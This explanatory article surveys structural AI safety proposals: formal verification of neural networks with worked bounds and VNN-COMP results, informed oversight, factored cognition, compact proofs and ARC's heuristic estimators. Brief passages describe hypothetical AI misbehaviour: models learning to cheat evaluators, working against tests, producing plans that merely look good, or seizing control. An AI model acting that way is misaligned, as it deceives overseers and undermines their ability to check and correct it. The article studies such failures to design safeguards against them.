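# Formal verification, informed oversight and factorisation: can AI be made safe by restricting how it is built and checked?

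## Restricting how an AI is built and checked instead of what it wants

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing harm, including harm their developers never intended. In much of this work, developers train a model and hope it ends up with good goals. Another line of work uses structural restrictions, which limit how developers build a system, what the system may do, or how people check its work. These restrictions do not depend on the system having good goals.

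Three proposals focus on restricting how an AI is built and checked instead of what it wants. Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property on every input it may receive. In informed oversight, a person or another AI judges the system's actions and knows enough of what the system knows to judge them well. Factorisation splits a task into small, mostly independent parts, so that someone with little context can do or check each one. The three were proposed separately, and no school of researchers unites them. They are grouped here because each relies on a restriction and depends little on the AI's character.

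A company might use an AI to maintain its servers. The AI installs updates, restarts machines that have stopped responding, deletes old files to free space and changes the firewall's rules. This work requires wide permissions, which would also allow it to wipe the customer database or let an intruder in. One way to prevent that is to shape what the AI wants. Its developer rewards careful work in thousands of simulated outages, hoping the model will come to care about the customers' data.

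The structural proposals would instead restrict how the company builds and checks the AI. Under formal verification, engineers would have to prove, before anyone switched the AI on, that no input can lead it to issue a command that deletes customer data. Under informed oversight, an overseer (a person, an AI or a combination of both) would have to approve each command, and would need to know enough of what the AI knew to tell a good command from a bad one. Under factorisation, the company would split the job of maintaining the servers into pieces, such as "does this line of the log report a disk error?", that someone who knows nothing else about the system can check.

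The line between content and structure is not always clear. An overseer's verdict acts as a structural limit when it blocks a command, but it also shapes content if the developer uses it as a reward in training. The distinction is still fairly common. *Can we make AI alignment framing less wrong* reports second-hand that Google DeepMind draws a similar one between mitigations inside the model and controls on the system around it.

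### Why good goals may not be enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, treats an AI's motivations and the options open to it as separate things to control. He considers the main difficulty with controlling motivations to be that nobody can safely test the result where it matters most. The company can build a copy of its network, plant a fake database in it and watch whether the AI leaves the database alone. But it can only find out what the AI does with a real chance to seize control by giving it that chance. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to get good behaviour in dangerous situations by training and testing in safe ones, and if the AI fails badly enough, they do not get a second try.

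Several other problems make the leap harder. Evaluators may be unable to tell whether a long series of complicated actions was any good, and they may teach the model to cheat by rewarding cheating they failed to notice. Even when they can recognise bad behaviour, training does not always remove it. Developers cannot stage some situations at all, such as a world in which someone has really cured cancer. The model may also work against the tests, and its inner workings are too opaque for anyone to see the reasons for its behaviour. Carlsmith adds that fewer tests are safe as models improve, because a more able model finds dangerous options in more places. For example, a system that can break through most security software is dangerous to run even in a test network.

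He does not think the task is hopeless. People trust a close friend not to kill them even though the friend has never had a good opportunity to, and engineers managed a Moon landing without rehearsing on the Moon. An AI also has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, and researchers can run far more experiments on a model than psychologists can on people. So the case for structural restrictions requires only that training an AI's goals might fail and that developers might not find out in time.

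A restriction should hold in that event too. If engineers have proved that the AI cannot issue a deletion command, the proof holds whether the AI wants to help the customers or ruin them. Ought, a non-profit that researched factorisation, made a more modest claim for its approach. If a system reasons only by steps that people endorse, any bad outcome would have to result from a chain of those steps. Ought called this far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point than a system whose reasoning nobody has supervised.

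Some proponents want to take the structural view further and restrict reasoning itself. For instance, they would limit how complicated a plan may become or how far its effects may spread. They are betting that all general intelligences share a few basic parts, such as a model of the world and a procedure that searches for plans. If so, engineers could restrict the search without understanding everything in the model. For example, a programmer who knows how a chess program searches through moves can stop it from considering any that sacrifice the queen, without understanding how it evaluates positions.

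The example also shows how much the approach requires. The programmer has to define "sacrifice", including whether it covers leaving the queen undefended by mistake, and needs a search procedure with a known place to insert the rule. Classical chess programs have such a place, but a large neural network has no obvious one. Nobody yet has a list of restrictions that would rule out catastrophe and leave a general system useful.

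### What designers can state, see or split

The basic worry about structural restrictions is that each one covers only what its designers managed to specify, observe or divide into smaller tasks. Some version of this worry already appears in the early texts behind all three proposals.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) is an early text on verification. It drew on a 2015 conference on the future of AI, first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, and was the basis for an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. The paper distinguishes verification (whether engineers built the system right) from validity (whether they built the right system). It gives the form of a verification theorem about an AI as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The requirements ψ are the specification,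 which is the precise statement of the property that the system should have.

Even if such a theorem is true, the system can still do harm for two reasons. First, the assumption φ may be false. Engineers might prove that the server AI never destroys the last copy of a file, assuming that the nightly backup has run. If the backup has not run, the AI could mistake the only copy for a duplicate and delete it. Second, the specification may be wrong. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will satisfy its specification by repeatedly dumping and collecting the same dirt. In the server room, a rule against deleting customer data does not forbid encrypting the data and throwing away the key. More proof does not fix a wrong specification, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no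 formal definition, so engineers cannot prove that a specification captures them.

Informed oversight goes back to posts that Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote in 2016. *Informed oversight*, on Arbital, a reference site that carried his posts, states the problem with two agents. Agent A takes an action y, and an overseer B with goals U gives it a reward B(y). If B(y) is a good enough estimate of U(y), judged by what A itself can work out, then A does best by serving B's goals. But B may fail to produce such an estimate even when B is smarter than A. Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed informed oversight among eight topics for work on machine learning.

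A restriction can cover only what the overseer can see. Christiano described the dilemma in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. The overseer can either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large space of things the AI could have done.

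Ought presented its version of factorisation, called "factored cognition", in talks in the spring of 2018. A person in an isolated workspace receives one question and has perhaps 15 minutes to work on it. They can answer it, take notes or ask sub-questions, which go to other people in other workspaces. Ought's report from the end of that year describes the pieces of work as small and mostly free of context, so that people who do not know the big picture can supervise them (Ought, 2018). Christiano sat on Ought's board, and the tree of questions and sub-questions is essentially what he calls amplification, in which a person answers harder questions by delegating parts of them to copies of a model.

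Ought itself pointed to work that seems hard to split. One example is a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which a reader solves using concepts and habits built up over the earlier chapters. A newcomer could not acquire these in 15 minutes. Similarly, experienced server administrators may recognise a failing disk controller from a pattern they have seen over several years and could not easily write down as a list of questions.

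### Four tests of scaling

Most doubts about structural restrictions take the form "it works now, but it will not scale", and "scale" has several meanings. Ought called a method scalable if it becomes more helpful with better machine learning or more computing power, without further data from humans. Christiano, in Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, calls a method scalable if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable. He adds that asking whether a method scales makes sense only if one specifies the kind of progress it has to handle. Four kinds of growth matter for the three proposals, and a method can handle one but fail under another.

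The first is model size. Suppose the company places a small program, a gate, between the AI and the servers. The gate lets through commands on a fixed list and blocks all others, and engineers prove that it does exactly this. Their proof covers only the gate's few hundred lines of code, so it remains valid even if the developer replaces the AI with one a thousand times larger. By contrast, a proof about what the AI's own network will output has to account for the calculations inside the network.

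However, the gate fails on harder and vaguer tasks. "Restart any machine that has not answered for five minutes" translates well into a list of permitted commands, but "Keep the customers' data safe" does not, because the same change to the firewall can protect the data one day and expose it the next. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises this concern about using AI agents for safety research, a far more ambitious job. The paper describes that research as full of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" and predicts that undetected errors will add up to overconfident judgements that a system is safe.

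Even when a task is perfectly well defined, oversight can fail because of the capability gap, meaning how much more able the AI is than the overseer who judges it. "Bring the average response time under 50 milliseconds" is a clear goal, but a very able AI might achieve it with a change whose side effects the overseer cannot foresee. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives a reason to expect mistakes worse than random oversights here, because optimisation pressure leaves behind the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Christiano's example is a system that learns from a reward button in its user's hand. Once it plans parties much better than the user does, it learns to produce plans that look good to the user, whether or not they are good. The gap need not grow with model size, however, if the overseer is itself an AI that improves at the same rate.

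The last test is how much performance, money or time developers must give up to make a system safe, which is called the alignment tax. In *Scalable AI control*, the slides for a talk, Christiano (2017) set the goal that the safe version of any AI should be nearly as efficient as the unsafe one, since otherwise developers have an incentive to "skimp". He wrote in a post that a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy would seem great to him. Human approval of every decision falls well short of that standard. Christiano expected such control to become "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI improves, according to a grant summary in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, which Kumar (2016) published for the Future of Life Institute.

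The server case shows how quickly review time can grow. If the AI issues 100 commands a day and an engineer needs two minutes to judge each, review takes a little over three hours. At 10,000 commands a day, it takes 333 hours, or about 42 engineers working eight-hour shifts. The commands may be as simple as before and the engineers as competent to judge them, so the method still passes the tests of task difficulty and capability gap, but the company will drop it because review takes too much time.

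Restricting an AI can also make it perform worse. Christiano describes a car that learns to drive by copying an expert. However good the learning system becomes, the car never drives much better than a human, and it even copies the human delay of a few hundred milliseconds in reacting to brake lights. A server AI that only imitated the company's administrators would be limited in the same way. The administrators could follow what it did, but it would fall further behind each time a competitor installed a faster system.

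## Proving what a trained network will output

Unlike a proof about the gate in front of the company's servers, a proof about the AI itself has to cover a neural network, which is a long calculation whose numbers were set by training, not chosen by anyone. Testing shows only what the network does on the inputs that have been tried.

The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describe a tiny network that takes two numbers, passes them through three hidden units and outputs one number. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. From these three tests, most people would guess that the network returns approximately the larger input, but for 0 and −5 it outputs about 5.07 rather than a number near 0.

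Formal verification replaces the tests with a statement about every input in a range. Call the network f, the set of allowed inputs X and the property that the output should have ψ. A verifier is a program that has to do one of two things:

- prove that ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X, or
- find a counterexample, which is an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false.

In practice, a verifier searches for an input that makes the network violate the property, and it has a proof once it has ruled out every possible one. A verifier is sound if it never approves a network that violates the property, and complete if it approves every network that has the property. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes answer "unknown".

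### Why exact answers can take so long

Most of this work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If each unit output z itself, the whole network would be one linear function, and its largest output would be easy to find. Each ReLU bends that function where its z = 0.

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and computes

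y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The task is to prove that y ≤ 1.5. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, works out the range of each unit in turn. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 2. This bound is too loose because the method treats the units as independent and allows both to output 1 at once, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

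Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x ≤ 1. If x < 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y = −x ≤ 1. These cases cover every allowed input, so y never exceeds 1.

Here one split settled both units, because both depend directly on x. In a larger network, a split may settle only one. A unit is undecided if its input z is positive for some x in X and negative for others. With n undecided units, there can be 2ⁿ combinations of "on" and "off", each a separate case. Ten undecided units can give 1,024 cases, and sixty can give more than 10¹⁸, which would take a computer checking a million cases a second about 36,000 years.

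A cleverer method might avoid this, but probably not on every network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, credit the 2017 paper *Reluplex* with proving that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but every known method for finding them takes exponential time in the worst case. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

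The proof turns 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. The task in 3-SAT is to find true or false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems of this kind. Each network input stands for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One half of the network checks the clauses. For "a or b or not c", it can use ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The other half rejects inputs strictly between 0 and 1. It can use ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 but positive in between. A verifier that can always tell whether some input passes both halves can solve any 3-SAT problem.

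NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify. Checking every combination also eventually finishes, whereas the undecidability theorems show that no method can always give a correct answer for computer programs in general.

### Bounds first, cases only where needed

Verifiers avoid most of the 2ⁿ cases by using better bounds. CROWN, a widely used method, keeps each undecided unit between two straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

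λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. In the example above, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units. So ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property without any split. The lines preserve the fact that both units depend on the same x, which the intervals lose.

Lines are not always enough. Take the expression from the 3-SAT network, p = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), with x between −1 and 1, and try to prove that p ≤ 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives

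p ≤ (x + 1)/2 − λ(2x − 1).

With λ = 0, this shows only that p ≤ 1. An improved method, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes step by step. The best slope here, λ = 1/4, gives p ≤ 0.75, so the verifier still has to split on the first unit. If x < 0, both units are off and p = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs exactly x, so p ≤ x − λ(2x − 1), and λ = 1/2 gives p ≤ 0.5. That completes the proof without a split on the second unit, even though that unit is still undecided when x ≥ 0.

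This combination of bounds and splits is called branch-and-bound. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property. If they do not, it checks whether the input that seems to break the property really does. If that was a false alarm, it picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases, and repeats the process on each. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small network in which the original problem and both halves raise false alarms, and the next round of splits finds a real counterexample.

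The verifier saves work by closing cases early. If a network has 60 undecided units and the bounds prove a case after ten splits, the verifier can skip the 2⁵⁰ combinations of the other 50 units. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, also includes each split's condition ("this unit is on") directly in the bound calculation, so it does not have to solve a separate optimisation problem for every case, and a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of cases at once.

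The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. One entrant, SuperSimple, looked for counterexamples and then tried CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of the difference is due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

The order in which a verifier explores the splits also affects its speed. Zhang and colleagues had their verifier start with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample, and in tests on 690 problems it ran up to 80 times faster than existing methods. The speedup was largest for networks that violated the property. When the property holds, the verifier has to rule out a counterexample in every case, whatever the order.

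The wider the set X is, the more units are undecided. If X contains only tiny variations on one image, most units receive an input that stays on one side of zero and so create no cases. The number of undecided units also depends on how the network is written. ReluSplitter, a program used to make one set of competition problems, replaces a network with another that computes exactly the same function but has more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

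### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. In its main track, α,β-CROWN found a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%). The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers set in training) to 138 million. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of these networks, as reported by Ladner and colleagues.

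| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Drone stability | 275 | under 30 seconds on average | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 15 minutes on average | 60 of 60 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
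| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 problem. Some of those problems change only a single pixel, so X is very small. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, also made that set harder by removing those that an older CROWN-like method could easily prove.

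Still, the transformer result matters most for current AI, because language models are also transformers. The two transformers tested had only two or three layers, with three attention heads each (the parts that relate different pieces of the input to one another). Their designers had deliberately shrunk them, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the problems unresolved. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That might be a real advance, but the α,β-CROWN team had removed most problems with counterexamples when it assembled the set, so a verifier that wrongly approved everything could have scored just as well. ACT finished tenth overall and gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems.

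Verifiers have bugs, like any other program. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. They count a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so some errors probably go unnoticed. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. In the long term, the organisers want every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would make bugs in the verifier matter much less.

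Verifying harder properties of well-trained networks still takes a lot of computing time. A researcher at RWTH Aachen University gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the problems for one network. This kind of training also makes networks less accurate. Two networks trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classified about 84% of images correctly, compared with about 57% for two trained to resist changes of up to 8/255.

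More hardware gives only limited help. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the calculation between two GPUs in two different ways. Splitting both the weights and the bounds halved peak memory, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on one very wide network, but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. Splitting only the weights left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. It saved no memory in branch-and-bound, where the weights of one test network took up 1.5 megabytes and the adjustable slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. They tested only two GPUs, and more memory does not reduce the number of cases to check.

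Language models are much larger than any of these networks. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls a model with "only a few billion" parameters very small. A model with three billion would have more than 20 times as many parameters as VGG16 and about 40,000 times as many as the vision transformers. General-purpose verifiers are far from closing this gap. Researchers who work on compact proofs hope to narrow it by using what they know about a network's internal structure.

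### Most useful properties have no formula

A bigger computer would not solve the next problem, which is that somebody has to write down ψ. The most widely studied property is local robustness. It takes an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly and requires the same answer for every image x within a distance ε of it:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀)).

For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, so each colour value may change by at most one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The property is precise, and it is useful because attackers can fool many image classifiers with changes too small for a person to notice. But proving it does not show that the original answer was right, or how the network will classify pictures that look different from x₀.

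Bollig explains why researchers settle for properties like this. Proving that a network recognises dogs would require a formula specifying which grids of pixels show a dog. Nobody can write that formula, and anyone who could would have little need for the network. Engineers can state some other properties exactly, such as that a larger input never gives a smaller output, or that a loan decision does not change with the applicant's sex.

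"Do not deceive" is much harder to express as a formula than "recognises dogs". A language model takes in a sequence of numbers that stand for pieces of words, and outputs a set of probabilities for the next piece. A formula for deception would have to specify, in terms of those numbers, which sentences are false or misleading, what the model has represented as true, and what a reader would come to believe. A verifier can work with "the model never outputs this exact command", but a model could still deceive with countless other outputs.

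Some problems in the competition are an attempt to specify a property about language. One group is based on the ways people ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, and another on medical questions. The designers took a sentence, produced variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn them all into lists of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained these lists. The verifier had to prove that a small network with 128 hidden units put every point in the box into the right category.

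α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, but in 662 of them it found a counterexample. The proofs also cover only the small network. Nobody has verified the language model that turns sentences into numbers, so a new way of asking "are you human?" could land outside the box. Some of the counterexamples, conversely, may be points that no real sentence produces. The designers suggest using such verified networks as filters in front of larger systems. A filter of this kind would have a guarantee about boxes of numbers, and its usefulness would depend on how well the boxes match what people actually write.

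### Proofs about numbers that computers do not use

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic using real numbers, but computers store rounded numbers and round again after each operation. As a result, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), a common replacement for sigmoid functions that takes less computation. With real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A mathematically correct proof that the function never decreases would therefore not hold for the program. The paper cites earlier work in which such differences were large enough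 to invalidate many proofs about networks. An attacker who knows about these differences can also search for inputs where they matter.

One remedy is to verify the code itself, including the rounding, but leading software verifiers usually fail to do this. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

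Hatfield-Dodds calls proofs that treat these numbers as real numbers "completely irrelevant", which goes too far for properties that hold by a wide margin. In the first example above, the verifier needed y ≤ 1.5 and proved y ≤ 1, so a rounding error in the seventh decimal place could not matter. At least one competition entrant, PyRAT, also accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But a margin protects the proof only if someone has worked out how large the total error can become, which gets harder with every layer. Chips for large models often use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are rounded much more coarsely.

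### Is formal verification overrated?

Hatfield-Dodds wants verification to be one of many approaches to AI safety, and he maintained Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs by searching for inputs that break a stated property. But he complains that papers overclaim, and he objects to three hopes.

People could try to verify the models themselves, which he considers completely intractable because of the size and rounding problems above. They could also try to verify an AI's effects, given a mathematical model of the world and a definition of safety. He thinks this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model of the world matches reality. For example, one proposal is that DNA synthesis machines should prove that whatever they make is safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He would rather people spent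 the time asking directly what could go wrong.

The last hope is that AI could write verified software, which people would then use instead of generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software, but he expects machine learning to keep outperforming it at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies would keep using machine learning. A tool that only answers questions is also easy to turn into an agent, because someone can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and have a robot carry it out.

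His objection about size is hard to answer for language models, since verifiers in the competition still fail on many problems about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The objection is much weaker for the small networks that steer aircraft, drones and robots. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision, each have 300 units and five inputs. When researchers first tried to verify them, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems in under two minutes each.

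Formulas are also easier to write for controllers. Because controllers have few inputs, X can be every state the system might be in, and engineers can often define "safe" in terms of speeds and distances. Another group of competition problems does this for nine control tasks. The verifier has to show, for every state within fixed limits, that a system starting in the safe region satisfies its constraints and never leaves that region. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of these problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The counterexamples are useful too, because engineers can use them to fix the controller before anyone relies on it.

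Even these proofs depend on a description of the machine. In the drone problems, a small neural network, trained to approximate the equations of flight, predicts how the drone moves. The proof shows that the controller keeps the drone stable under this approximation. Engineers have to measure and fly a real drone to find out whether it behaves the same way.

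## Using a network's internal structure to shorten proofs or replace them

General-purpose verifiers get stuck checking cases partly because they don't use information about what a network has learned to do. In the last section, a verifier needed a split or sloped lines to bound y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But anyone who recognises this formula as the absolute value of x can see that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1.

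Nobody labels the parts of a trained network in this way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply the labels by working back from a network's weights to the algorithm it has learned. Some use what they find to write shorter proofs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, wants to replace proofs entirely with estimates of the network's behaviour calculated from its structure.

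### Proving that a network finds the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. On average, they answered 99.92% of inputs correctly.

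The theorem to prove is that a given network's accuracy, averaged over all possible inputs, is at least some number b. Unlike local robustness, this covers the whole range of inputs. The obvious proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (16.8 million) inputs and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The team limited each input to four numbers because this proof would have taken too much computation with five.

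To find a shorter proof, the researchers reverse-engineered the network. An attention head gives each input number a weight and passes on a weighted average. In these networks, the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1, and the head copies the number with the most weight. Given 12, 50, 47 and 7, it puts about 40 (3.4³) times as much weight on 50 as on 47, so the network outputs 50.

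The first shortcut uses only the fact that the head takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 12, 50, 31, 7. The largest number is 50, and the 7 has to be treated separately because the network reads off its answer at the last position. If the network is right when the two remaining places both hold 12, and also when they both hold 31, then it is right when they hold 12 and 31. So the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. There are at most 64³ (262,144) such combinations, and the proof assumes the worst order for each.

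A still shorter proof uses the rest of the mechanism. Since small numbers get very little weight, the proof treats all numbers well below the largest as one group and assumes that the most harmful number in the group is present. This means it only has to check pairs of numbers. The table gives the average results over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
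| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

In the last row, a small algebraic change doubled the accuracy that the team could prove. The change moves a term shared by two parts of a score into one place before taking the worst case. Suppose one part is y and the other is −y plus a tiny remainder, with y between 0 and 10. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, although y cancels and the true total is close to 0. Interval bounds fail for the same reason.

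Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs consistently gave weaker bounds. How much weaker depended on how well the explanation behind the proof fitted the network. One group of proofs approximates the attention weights by a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, and ignores the rest. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were stronger for networks that followed this pattern more closely, though the relationship was loose (R² = 0.41 in the clearest case).

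The leftovers were the main obstacle, even though the "larger numbers get more" pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices, and when the team simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that all the small errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the resulting bound useless. A hundred errors of 0.01 each can add up to 1 if they all have the same sign. If their signs are random, the total will typically be around 0.1, but the team could not simply assume random signs in a proof.

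Even the good bounds are a poor fit for safety. A network with a proven accuracy of 95.3% could still fail on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the bound does not identify which ones. Average accuracy is the wrong thing to prove when a single bad command can wipe a database. The method also allows other scores, such as one with a huge penalty for that command, but the bound then has to be extremely tight to be useful.

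Later work studies harder toy problems. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines a network that adds numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Its hidden units together approximate an integral, like finding an area by adding up thin strips. Checking the units on every input takes work proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights. The aim was to reduce this to the sum of the two. For 10,000 inputs and 100,000 weights, that would mean 110,000 steps instead of a billion.

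According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have proved meaningful bounds for modular addition and for a wider family of operations from group theory. They wrote all of those proofs by hand, which the paper calls the key bottleneck for larger models. It proposes starting from a sparse crosscoder, a second network that redescribes the first one's activity using a small number of features shared across layers. For now, compact proofs may be more useful for grading explanations than for certifying networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses them this way, counting an explanation as good if it yields a tight bound from a short proof.

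### Estimates that assume independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way around the leftover errors is to replace the worst case with a typical case. ARC, which funded their project, had been working on this idea since Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

A heuristic argument derives an estimate from the structure of a system, using default guesses for whatever has not been worked out. The usual default is to treat two quantities as independent until someone finds a reason why they are related. For the hundred errors above, this would give an estimate of 0.1, which would be revised if someone showed that the errors line up. Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic argument can be wrong, and further argument can overturn it.

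In exchange, a heuristic argument may work where proof does not. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out that a large model can have complex properties that have a short heuristic argument but no short proof. People also don't have to understand the argument. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network could be as big as the network and just as unreadable, so it wants a program to read the explanation.

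Such arguments are appealing for safety because they can cover events too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a network issues a dangerous command only when z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is greater than 5, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then z also follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so it exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million inputs. Someone who tested a million random inputs would probably see no dangerous command. We can calculate the probability from the two weights without running the network.

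The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example with a larger gap. A catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, and each has a probability of one in a million, so the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, or more than 30,000 years at a million runs a second. Estimating the three conditions' probabilities separately would take about three million runs, or three seconds.

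### The matching sampling principle

ARC needed a standard for how good such estimates should be, and in 2025 it settled on random sampling. Let M be a network with weights θ and a single number as its output. Sampling estimates the average output by running M on 1/ε² random inputs, and its expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some estimator G, given the weights and a suitable explanation π no longer than about the size of the network, can always do as well:

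(G(θ, π, ε) − average of M)² ≤ ε² × variance of M.

G may take no longer than the 1/ε² runs would, up to a constant factor. It must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it can't rely on unseen behaviour resembling observed behaviour. ARC says it has no formal definition of this. As stated, the conjecture has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, a randomly chosen question, and requiring G to do well on average over all the questions.

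The "mechanistic" condition leads to some odd behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, and G has checked 100 of the roughly one million possible inputs and got the output 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average output of 1. But if the only explanation G has suggests an average of 0, G has to estimate 100 in a million, or 0.0001, because nothing in the structure links the inputs it has checked to the rest. If the network does always output 1, G's estimate will be badly wrong until someone gives it an explanation of why.

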